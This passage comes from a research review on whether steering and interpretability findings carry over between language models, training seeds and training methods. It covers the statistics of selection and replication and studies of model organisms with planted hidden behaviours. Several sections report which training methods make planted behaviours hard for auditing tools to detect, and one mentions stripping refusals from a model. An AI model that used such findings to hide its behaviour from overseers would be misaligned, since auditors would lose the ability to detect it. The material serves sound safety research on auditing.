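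Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' designs and found nothing that reliably predicts where the methods fail. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Training a model to follow instructions tended to help function vectors but hurt task vectors.

The table doesn't isolate differences between models, since a model-task pair can also fail because the task is hard to steer in any model. For example, translation out of English did poorly with function vectors in many models. The study is still strong evidence that these methods don't work in language models in general, even with a fresh search in each one.

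### Evidence that models behave alike

The other reply to the argument is that models trained in similar ways respond in similar ways, so τ is small. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) give the best-known support for this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built contrastive steering vectors, the kind the imagined team uses, for 40 datasets, each representing one behaviour, in two quite different models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They chose one layer per model on validation data and measured steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against steering strength.

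Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen. The rank correlation was 0.769 on prompts like those used to build the vectors and 0.586 after changes to the prompts. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model.

The correlation supports a narrower conclusion. A true effect $\theta_{dm}$ for dataset $d$ in model $m$ has four parts:

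$$\theta_{dm} = \mu + a_d + b_m + c_{dm}$$

Here $a_d$ is how steerable the behaviour is across models, $b_m$ is how responsive the model is to steering across behaviours, and $c_{dm}$ is how well that behaviour and model suit each other. If Qwen responded 10 points less than Llama to every vector, the datasets would rank the same in both models and the correlation would be perfect. A high correlation is therefore evidence that $a$ varies more than $c$, but it gives no information about $b$. Two models would also be too few to estimate the spread of $b$.

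Whether a finding is likely to carry over to other models depends partly on whether the team selected among behaviours or among models. If it tried forty behaviours in one model and published the best, much of that behaviour's lead should reappear in other models. But Tan and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect similar success elsewhere if the team tried one behaviour in ten models and published only the best model.

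Later work supports the role of the dataset. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat, the only model tested, works more reliably when activations for the two kinds of answer separate well along the steering direction. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) report a strong link between this separation and steerability across diverse settings, even after controlling for the layer and the dataset. Measuring separation takes little compute, so a team can use it to guess whether a vector will work in a new model.

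How well a steering vector works can depend heavily on the pairing of model and dataset. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steers models to acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a cue in the prompt that may have influenced their answer. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the vectors had almost no effect in Gemma 3 4B, but in Qwen 3.5 9B, GPQA was the only dataset where they worked consistently. A team that tested only one of these models and generalized from its GPQA result would be wrong about the other.

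The spread between models also depends on the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applies function vectors to 12 tasks in six models, using the best layer and strength for each. Accuracy on forming past tenses was between 0.82 and 0.98 in every model, but accuracy on naming a thing's category was 0.085 in a Llama model and 0.902 in a Gemma model. Steering worked best where the model already did well on the task without help, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Function vectors may well draw on abilities the model already has. If so, a simple test of the new model would predict some of the spread.

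Two other results generalise better. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fits a direction for correct answers on 200 questions and tests it on 617 others. After a first test in Qwen2 7B, the same procedure worked in five more models, and in all six the direction had a specific effect of at least 4 percentage points. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to predict which layers respond to steering. Although the layers differed, the predictions correlated with the real effect in all 12 combinations tested across four models, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.93.

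### Carrying a tool from one model to another

A stricter test of similarity is to build a tool in one model and use it in another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this for 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 pairs of a source and a target. They ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's. They then passed the source's tool through the map and compared its effect in the target with that of the target's own tool:

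$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the result with no tool.

One tool was a refusal direction, which makes a model decline requests when added to its activations. Another was a correctness direction, which is used to pick the best of several candidate answers. The table gives the average recovery, with the correctness direction tested on ARC's science questions and TruthfulQA.

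| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% |

The added prompts changed the result. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough. Once there were enough prompts, model family and size hardly mattered, and a direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters steered one with 70 billion as well as the larger model's own direction did.

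Armstrong and colleagues explain this by coverage. A map can learn only about directions along which its training prompts vary, so a tool that points in other directions is weakened or lost in transfer. They proved that if two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the transferred tool's expected error comes only from the part the prompts don't cover. They also defined a coverage score from 0 to 1 that requires no labels from the target model. Refusal directions recovered 99% on average when the score was at least 0.95, and 4% when it was below 0.8.

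Earlier results were less encouraging. In Syed (2026), *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, transfers of steering directions between model families would have looked successful without random-direction controls. The paper studied models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Within Llama, steering with the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 83 to 32 out of 115, and random directions had less than half that effect. A direction carried from Gemma to Qwen seemed to work just as well, cutting misaligned answers from 70 to 27. But in all six cross-family transfers with controls, including this one, a random direction had at least half the effect of the transferred direction.

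Poor coverage could explain Syed's failures, but so could the difference between refusal and misalignment. Poor coverage could also explain a failure within one model family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) takes vectors that control the output language and transfers them from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. For Bulgarian and English, the smaller model's own vector reached 31% accuracy, while the transferred vector reached 1%. Vectors for common languages transferred better than those for rare ones, as one would expect if the data used to fit the map between the models contained little text in the rare languages.

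#### Recovery is different from effect size

The 110 pairs are the best evidence so far that different models contain corresponding directions. They don't show that the directions are equally useful in each model. Recovery is the carried tool's effect divided by the target's own effect, so it can be 100% even when both effects are small.

Armstrong and colleagues also counted a model as a target only if the model's own tool worked on it. This is sensible because otherwise there is nothing to recover, but it excludes failures that a general claim has to include. They left out Mistral 7B for refusal because it rarely refused even harmful requests. They also left out two of the 11 models for ARC. For Qwen2.5 72B, they moved the refusal direction from half to three quarters of the way through the layers because the model's own direction had no effect at the earlier point.

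The models' own tools were all built in the same way, so differences in their effects show how much the models vary. On ARC, the correctness direction changed accuracy by −3 to +35 points across 11 models, with an average of 18 and a standard deviation of 11. With 500 test questions, measurement error has a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so the true spread is close to the 10 points in the worked example. A paper that featured the best model would report about twice the average gain. On TruthfulQA, the same models gained 31 to 44 points, with an average of 38 and a standard deviation of 4, so featuring the best model would overstate the average gain by only 6 points.

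The two smallest models gained the least on ARC, and the largest gained the most. Someone who had tested only small models for convenience would have underestimated this tool.

### What selection does to each kind of claim

The claim that an effect exists in at least one model can hold even if that model was chosen for its result, because the claim doesn't cover the others. In the worked example, the winning model's 22-point effect is 4.4 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001, or 0.0001 after multiplying by ten to allow for the ten models. An effect in one model is often enough to matter for safety, since a way to strip refusals from one widely used model is a problem even if it fails in every other. But the measurement has to be sound, and both DoLa's scoring and Syed's random directions show how an apparent effect can have a different cause from the one claimed.

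A claim about one deployed model requires held-out data only from that model. In the example, the right figure is 18.8, and the 5 is irrelevant to anyone who uses only the winning model. Trott compares such research to the study of individual cases in psychology, where generality isn't a concern. Trott also considers the objection that automated tools could soon repeat an analysis in every new model, which would make generalising less important. That would work for a developer who can inspect its own system. But outside researchers who measure an open model and draw conclusions about a closed one are making a claim about a different model. A developer who reuses the figure after an update is doing the same, since even two training runs of the same design can differ.

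A general claim needs a sample of models that were not chosen for their results, which the team in the example already has. The mean of all ten scores is an unbiased estimate of the true average effect, 5, with a standard error of 3.5, and the spread of the scores shows how much the effect varies. The team loses this information if it publishes only the highest score.

Whether a finding is likely to hold in other models depends on how many models were tested. That number can look larger than it is when a paper counts each task and layer as a separate condition. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that certain components of steering vectors reverse the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions they tested. Those conditions cover four tasks and three layers in each of only three models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If only half of all models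 behaved this way, three models picked at random would still all do so one time in eight.

The claim also has to specify which population of models it covers. Trott points out that developers release models for research or commercial reasons, so the available ones aren't a representative sample of possible models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that nearly all the field's work concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models, which makes it hard to tell whether a finding applies to language models in general or only to transformers. A team can sample from a population such as "open, instruction-tuned transformers released since 2023", but not from "language models" as a whole.

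A general claim has to specify what stays the same across models. Trott's possibilities include what a component does, where it sits, when it forms during training and how it connects to other components. What the refusal direction does seems fairly consistent, since the models' own directions worked in 10 of Armstrong and colleagues' 11 models. But a claim that it works halfway through the layers would be false for Qwen2.5 72B.

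## How results vary with the training run and the training method

Two models with the same design and training data can differ internally because training starts from random weights. Different starting weights produce a different network that predicts text about equally well, so a finding about one released model may depend partly on the weights it started from. When researchers deliberately train a behaviour into a model, the training method also affects how easily anyone can find that behaviour afterwards.

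### Retraining from another random seed

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched Pythia-14M, a tiny language model with six layers of four attention heads each, for heads that help it distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous noun, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main version of the model, the head that linked the noun most strongly to the word before it was in layer 3. Disabling two of that layer's heads, singly or together, lowered the model's score, as a percentage of its original score, by about 21 percentage points more than disabling the other two.

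Rivière and Trott then examined nine versions that differed only in their seed. The key head developed at the same stage in all of them, with the largest change between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. It was in layer 3 in about half of the versions and in layer 4 in the rest. They didn't repeat the disabling experiment on these versions, so the only evidence that the heads do the same job is when they developed and what they attend to. Trott found the same pattern for heads that attend to the preceding token. These heads appeared at about the same point in training across several Pythia models, but their layer varied between seeds and even more between models.

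Pythia-14M consistently develops a head that links a noun to its modifier, but that head is in layer 3 only about half the time. Similarly, an effect that a team found at layer 11 can appear at a different layer when the same model is retrained. Someone who checked only layer 11 of the retrained copy would wrongly conclude that the effect had failed to replicate. Robbani's best all-round head in Mistral-7B might well turn up elsewhere if that model were retrained.

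Middle layers seem to vary most between training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small model designs, most of them 50 times. For each attention head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy and averaged the similarities. In one 8-layer design, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. These scores probably overstate the similarity, because each uses the best match among several heads. When they allowed matches in any layer, heads in the middle often matched a head in a neighbouring layer, which fits the shift in Pythia-14M. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, made heads more consistent in the deeper designs and hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

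Steering vectors and most probes use a layer's main activations, to which all the heads add their output. Bali and colleagues found these activations more consistent between copies than the heads were. The comparison is loose, because they used linear CKA for the activations and another measure for the heads, and CKA can be high even for unrelated layers. Still, the best layer for a steering vector may change less with retraining than the location of a single head.

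### Why a planted behaviour can be unusually easy to find

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a behaviour so that they can study it. They often use one to test whether an interpretability tool can uncover something hidden. They usually make one by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples.

A model organism can be a selected case even if nobody tried several and kept the best. If the usual training method leaves the behaviour in an easily readable form, every organism made that way is a favourable case, like the first ten sites in the energy-saving programme that Allcott studied, so testing more of them wouldn't remove the bias.

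Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and its original model on unrelated text, then subtracted the original's activations from the organism's. The differences often revealed the subject of the finetuning. They concluded that these traces were artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training on varied data, and advised researchers to mix as much unrelated data as possible into the finetuning set.

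### "The Model Organism Lottery"

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They trained three harmless behaviours into two open models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The behaviours were giving false advice about baking cakes (such as using butter straight from the freezer), favouring Italian dishes when food comes up, and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

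They used seven training methods. Three start from a finished model and train it on one of the following:

- transcripts of conversations that show the behaviour
- synthetic documents, such as news articles, that convey it indirectly
- pairs of replies in which the preferred one shows it, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO)

Each of these comes in two versions, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, puts the behaviour into less than 2.5% of the data for a model's main round of preference training. It is meant to resemble how a behaviour might arise in ordinary development.

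Two models, three behaviours and seven methods give 42 organisms. Another 19 repeat some of them with reordered or newly generated data, for a total of 61. Szablewski and colleagues released the first version of the study in July 2026. It had 54 organisms and tested sparse autoencoders instead of one of the current tools. In the current version, only one of the 12 organisms tested with autoencoders scored above the noise on the main measure.

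#### Matching the strength of the behaviour

A tool may find a behaviour more easily just because the model shows it more often. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each organism showed its behaviour on relevant prompts, and adjusted the learning rate and amount of training until the rates matched. On 435 new prompts, the OLMo organisms gave false cake advice in 23 to 31% of replies, favoured Italian food in 9 to 15%, and mentioned submarines in 75 to 81%. Nearly all were within six points of the integrated version, but the two cake organisms trained on documents were about seven points below it.

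They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared on unrelated prompts, and that a language model couldn't guess it from ordinary replies. The two OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents failed the second check, so the main results leave out document training for submarines.

Two organisms matched on one rate can still behave differently in other ways. A summary of *The Model Organism Lottery* suggests that the training methods still produce differences in behaviour that this rate misses.

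#### What the four tools found

All four tools worked mainly from the difference between an organism's activations and those of the model it came from.

Activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words. An investigator, also a language model, read the descriptions and guessed the behaviour without knowing what to look for. The table gives the share of correct guesses, averaged across behaviours and both models. "Students" are organisms that never saw the original training data. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 by training a clean model on replies from either an organism built on the other base model or a model instructed to show the behaviour.

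| Organisms | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of organisms trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of organisms given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated organisms | 4.8% |

For the steering test, Szablewski and colleagues added the activation difference to the organism's activations while it wrote about unrelated subjects, and an investigator compared the steered replies with ordinary ones. Success again varied widely, and integrated organisms ranked at or near the bottom for each behaviour.

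The logit lens score, again computed on the activation difference, is the average probability of tokens that a judge with access to the answer labels as related to the behaviour. Many scores for the cake and food behaviours were no higher than noise. For the submarine behaviour in OLMo, scores depended heavily on the training method and the layer.

| Training method | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
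|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO afterwards, with unrelated data | 0.0002 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO afterwards | 0.0003 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, with unrelated data | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At layer 15, the behaviour was 20 times as visible in the organism trained on transcripts as in the integrated one, although the transcript-trained organism mentioned submarines slightly less often. The Jacobian lens, a variant that corrects for how later layers transform the activations, gave broadly similar results. The two lenses are identical by construction at the last layer, so their agreement is only partly independent confirmation.

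#### Noise and repeated runs

To estimate noise, Szablewski and colleagues applied the judge for one behaviour to organisms with a different behaviour. For the oracles, this noise floor was at most 6.4% at one layer and zero at the other, far below the 30-point gap between integrated organisms and the overall average.

This floor doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. For that, the OLMo cake organisms were trained three times by each method, with the data in a different order each time. Scores from runs of the same method were mostly very close, and even the exceptions varied much less than scores for different methods. The training method therefore matters more than the order of the data, at least for this behaviour. But the cake behaviour was generally hard to find, and scores near zero have little room to vary. Repeated runs also started from the same weights,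 so they leave out the kind of variation that moved the heads in Pythia-14M.

#### The best of two or three layers

For their main scores, Szablewski and colleagues report the better of two layers for the oracles and the best of three for the other tools, which tends to inflate the scores. Each layer's score for the oracles comes from 120 guesses, so the inflation would be less than three points if the guesses were independent. But the guesses reuse the same evidence, so it could be somewhat larger.

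Inflation of that size can't explain the differences between training methods, because every organism gets the same number of tries. But it makes the tools look better than they would to an auditor, who can't pick the best layer without knowing the answer. The submarine organism trained on transcripts was the hardest of the five to read at layer 14 and the easiest at layer 15, so an auditor who had settled on layer 14 would have reached the opposite conclusion about that method from one who had settled on layer 15. Because the selection favours the tools, it strengthens the finding that they often failed.

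#### Which trends held across behaviours

Integrated organisms had the lowest or second-lowest score, or very nearly so, with oracles and steering for every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food. Students of trained organisms were also harder for the oracles to read on average, for every behaviour and base model, possibly because the original training data have an unnatural style that leaves traces, while a student learns from replies in its teacher's ordinary style. Students of instructed models were relatively easy to read, so training on another model's replies may not be enough to hide a behaviour. But some of those students also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts, which makes the comparison unclear.

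The ranking of the other training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Adding unrelated data didn't reliably help hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable drop with far less unrelated data. Submarine organisms were generally harder to read when trained on newly generated examples than on adapted ones, though the size of the difference varied widely.

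### Damage from the training method

Two organisms can show a behaviour equally often even if training has damaged one of them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 19 of the OLMo organisms from the lottery study. Those trained on transcripts mixed with unrelated data scored about 3.9 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 5.3 for the original model. Organisms trained with DPO mostly stayed close to the original.

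Wang and colleagues also found that the logit lens revealed more about the less damaged organisms when applied directly to their activations, without subtracting the original model's. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the organisms' general knowledge. But DPO organisms scored higher on both, so the cause could be the training method rather than the damage. The direct readings are also tiny, and none reached a probability of 0.001 in Szablewski and colleagues' own measurements.

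Such a correlation can be misleading, as a second group of 80 organisms shows. Each followed a hidden decision rule, and several tools seemed to work better on the more capable organisms. So did a baseline that saw only ten of an organism's answers, even though general ability could not have affected it. Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to the simplicity of the rules. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training them in does less damage to an organism's general ability. The correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for simplicity.

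In a third group, trained to show bias in medical questions, the relationship depended on the type of bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in organisms that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in organisms that had kept better conversational skills.

### The case for model organisms

Researchers know what they trained into a model organism, so they can count how often a tool finds it and how often the tool raises a false alarm. They have no known answer to check the tool against when it indicates that a deployed model has a naturally arising hidden goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends tasks with known answers, including finding an organism's hidden goal, as feedback that keeps researchers from fooling themselves. Minder and colleagues also remain optimistic about organisms, despite the traces they found. The lottery study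 itself needed known answers to measure the tools' failures.

Even when a tool correctly identifies the behaviour of a conventional model organism, that behaviour may have been unusually easy to find, so the success is weak evidence that the tool would find a natural behaviour. Failure is more informative, especially when the tool could compare the organism with the original model, which auditors of real systems often can't do.

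Nobody knows where natural behaviours fall between the easiest and hardest organisms to read. Integrated DPO looks more like ordinary development, but it changes only one stage of training. Students are harder to read but not necessarily more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier in training to be even harder to find, but they haven't tested this.

### What a representative benchmark would include

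Benchmarks often cover several behaviours but few training methods. Suppose a benchmark combines each of $B$ behaviours with each of $R$ training methods, both sampled at random from those that matter. Ignoring measurement error, the variance of a tool's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{br}^2}{BR}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the spread between behaviours, $\sigma_r$ the spread between training methods, and $\sigma_{br}$ the spread from how particular behaviours and methods combine. If a benchmark uses a single method, adding behaviours does not reduce the middle term. The changing rankings in the lottery study suggest that the last term is large too, so a benchmark needs a variety of both behaviours and methods.

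Szablewski and colleagues recommend varying the training objective, the data mixture and the base model. They suggest including students of DPO organisms, which are hard cases but take few resources to train, and integrated organisms where researchers have access to the original training data. They also recommend that benchmarks match organisms on how often they show their behaviour and report that rate, and they advise against drawing conclusions from a single organism.

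Wang and colleagues also suggest checking that a model organism still has its general abilities and writes naturally. They advise against mixing in conversation data by default, because it made their medical organisms' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. They suggest instead moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones. One organism gave biased answers just as often after a fifth of the change from training was undone.

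These recommendations still leave out behaviours that arise in pretraining, in the first round of instruction training or in reinforcement learning. A benchmark meant to represent natural behaviours would need model organisms from each of those stages. It would also need models with more than a billion parameters, since one-billion-parameter models are probably too small for sophisticated deception. Its designers would have to weight the training methods without knowing how often each one produces natural behaviours. Reporting a separate score for each method would let readers choose their own weights.

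## Replicating a finding on models kept out of the search

The imagined team tried its recipe on twenty models that had played no part in the search, and found that its 24-point effect averaged only 6 points across them. That average is trustworthy only if the team settled the details of the recipe before testing it on the twenty. If it had tried several versions on them and reported the best, it would have repeated its original mistake with more models.

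### The design

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the eligible models and divide them into a search set and a confirmation set, keeping each model family on one side.
2. Try anything on the search set.
3. Write down the rule for choosing the layer and strength, the exact prompts, the metric, the grounds for excluding a model, and what will count as success.
4. Run this plan once on every model in the confirmation set.
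5. Report every model, including the failures and the excluded ones.

A team can reasonably exclude some models, such as one that never agrees with a mistaken user and so has no sycophancy to reduce. But the team has to decide this from the unsteered model's answers. If it drops models in which steering had little effect, it is selecting on the result again.

The team needs one criterion for success in each model and another for the general claim. Requiring success in every model is usually too strict. If steering works in all ten confirmation models and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, all ten tests will succeed only 11% of the time, and on average two will fail. The team should also specify in its plan the smallest effect that would matter, so that it can distinguish a model where steering doesn't work from one where the test was too small to detect an effect.

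### Reusing a layer or reusing a rule

Researchers also have to state in the plan whether they will carry over a fixed setting, such as layer 14 at strength −2, or a rule for finding one, such as trying every layer on 50 validation questions and testing the best layer on 50 other questions. The rule can find a layer that works in a new model even if the fixed layer doesn't work there.

Results can differ greatly between layers, even within one model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed nine numbered sentences to OLMo 3 32B, an open model. They altered its activations for one sentence and asked it which one. The model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they made the change at layer 0, but only 37.7% when they made it at layer 6 with the same strength. Guessing would give 11%. A replication that reused layer 6 would have missed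 most of the ability.

Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose layer 0 after seeing the sweep, though luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 52 points. The choice matters more for their result on earlier versions of the model, saved during training. They applied the same setting to these versions and found that the model's answers became accurate long after a probe could read the location. Because that setting was the best one for the finished model, the earlier versions may have looked worse than they would have at their own best settings.

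In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure on models from three families, choosing the layer and strength on calibration examples and measuring accuracy on separate test examples. The model had to say which of ten positions they had altered, or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Qwen3 4B named the right one 54% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. In each model, one or two attention heads helped select the position, but they were in layer 24 in Qwen, layer 17 in Llama and layer 29 in Gemma. A search at the same fixed layer in all three would have found them in at most one model.

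The rule also made success more likely, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best during calibration. The test scores therefore describe relatively easy concepts.

### Preregistration when many analyses are defensible

A preregistration publishes a dated plan before the results are known. This matters even for honest teams, because they can make reasonable choices and still drift towards the ones that give a clear result.

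Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can change a finding about circuits, the sets of internal connections that produce a behaviour. The study used GPT-2 small and a standard task in which the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to switch off a connection and how to score the result, and took every option from published work. This gave 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 found a circuit. A fixed program then described each circuit by the layers it mainly used and by its size. The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random lead to different descriptions:

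$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of analyses that lead to description $c$, and $N$ is the total.

The flip rate was 73%. The analyses most often described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers (41%), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%). Two careful teams studying the same model and task could therefore publish contradictory findings. Agreeing on the metric, the most influential single choice, would lower the flip rate only to 59%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and described them only by their layers, the rate was still 27%.

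The circuits weren't arbitrary, since descriptions of random circuits of equal size flipped more often. The figures don't give every choice equal weight, because more than half of the analyses found no circuit, and about half of the rest used the same metric out of the four. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

Preregistering one of these analyses shows readers that the team didn't choose it for its result, but not whether the early or the late layers are the right answer. When a finding depends this much on the choice of analysis, it is better to preregister a range of analyses and report them all, as Mahale did. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, and kept a dated log of every departure from the plan, noting whether each decision came before or after seeing the affected result.

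Vaccaro offers a template for preregistering experiments on AI models. Researchers using it report the exact version of each model, the prompts word for word, how they treat refusals, and the instructions for any model that judges the replies. They also report how many prompts and which models they tried beforehand. If a team tried fifteen prompts and registered the best one, that prompt may have done well by chance, and only new data will show whether it did. Vaccaro cites early evidence from the social sciences that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Reduced selection could explain this, although researchers who preregister may also ask different questions.

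### How many examples and how many models

Vaccaro also recounts a large project from 2015 that repeated published psychology studies. The repeated effects were about half as large as the originals, and only 36% were significant, compared with 97% of the originals. A team planning a replication should expect some shrinkage too. As in genetics, if the true effect is half the reported one, the replication needs four times as many examples. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With 50 questions the imagined team's standard error was about 7 points, which gives these numbers for one model:

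| True effect in points | 24 | 17 | 12 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needed | 33 | 67 | 133 | 534 |

A replicator who believes the published effect of 24 points would use 33 questions. In a model where the true effect is 6 points, that test has only about an 11% chance of success.

More questions can't make up for too few models. Suppose $k$ randomly drawn models all show the effect, and a share $p$ of all models have it. The chance of this clean sweep is $p^k$. The lowest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

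$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Models tested, all successful | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest compatible share of models | 37% | 55% | 74% | 86% | 95% |

Success in 3 of 3 models is therefore compatible with an effect that most models lack. A single failure also makes the evidence much weaker. Success in 10 of 10 models is compatible with an effect present in as few as 74% of models, but with 9 of 10 that figure drops to 61%.

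Models from one family count for less because they tend to succeed or fail together. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Ten models from two families of five, with $\rho = 0.5$, count as about 3.3. The lowest compatible share then falls from 74% to roughly 41%. A team rarely knows $\rho$, so a cautious reader can count families instead of models.

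Ten models also give only a rough idea of how much the effect varies. If their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 7 to 18.

### Concept injection

Several teams have tried to repeat one prominent finding on other models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, tested whether a model detects a thought that a researcher injects into it. Lindsey computed a vector for a word such as "bread" by taking the model's activations for that word and subtracting its average activations for other words. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations while it read the question and replied.

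A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and identified the thought correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

The 20% rate was selected because it was the highest, so luck may have inflated it. Lindsey tried 50 words at each layer, and the standard error of a 20% rate over 50 trials is almost 6 points. The inflation is probably modest, because a reworded prompt gave 18%. Luck alone can't explain the effect, because there were no false alarms in 100 trials, which implies a false alarm rate below about 3%.

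Lindsey compared nine Claude models, using the layer and strength that worked best for each. He applied the same selection rule to every model, rather than the same layer, but did not test the chosen settings on separate data. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. All nine models come from one developer, but the abstract draws its conclusion about current language models.

#### The open-model replications

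*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the model Lindsey tested. Other teams therefore had to use different models, and most changed other parts of the experiment too.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) is the closest replication, using Lindsey's 50 words and 771 more. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before asking about the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the circuit responsible, but Lindsey co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent replication.

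| Study | Main models | Fixed before the main results | Chosen from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 405B | Words; layers and strengths for Qwen, taken from an earlier replication | Range of strengths for Llama |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Middle third of the layers, one strength | Which of 24 prompts to highlight |
| Singh and colleagues | Five models from three families | Best layer and strength, rerun on new trials | Which prompt wording to show in the main text |
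| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | Lindsey's method for computing vectors | Model, layer and strength |

Lederman and Mahowald report results for every layer. Depending on the layer, the Qwen model claimed to detect an injection in 4 to 54% of its coherent replies, and the Llama model in 4 to 32%. These figures aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, which counts only replies that also named the right word. Qwen named the right word in at most 14% of replies, and Llama in at most 13%.

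Neither model gave a false alarm, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Those results are compatible with true false alarm rates of up to 9.5% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama, so the layers with detection rates around 4% may show no effect at all. For Llama, they also kept only injection strengths with a peak detection rate of at least 25%, which selects partly on the result.

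In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study, the effect of injecting a thought depended heavily on the prompt. When they only asked the model about an injected thought, injecting one raised its probability of answering "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they first showed the model a text on how it might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The same text had the opposite effect in Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy was 75% without the text and 38% with it, while guessing would give 50%. A replicator who used the Qwen model's best prompt for that question on Llama would have concluded that Llama can't do the task.

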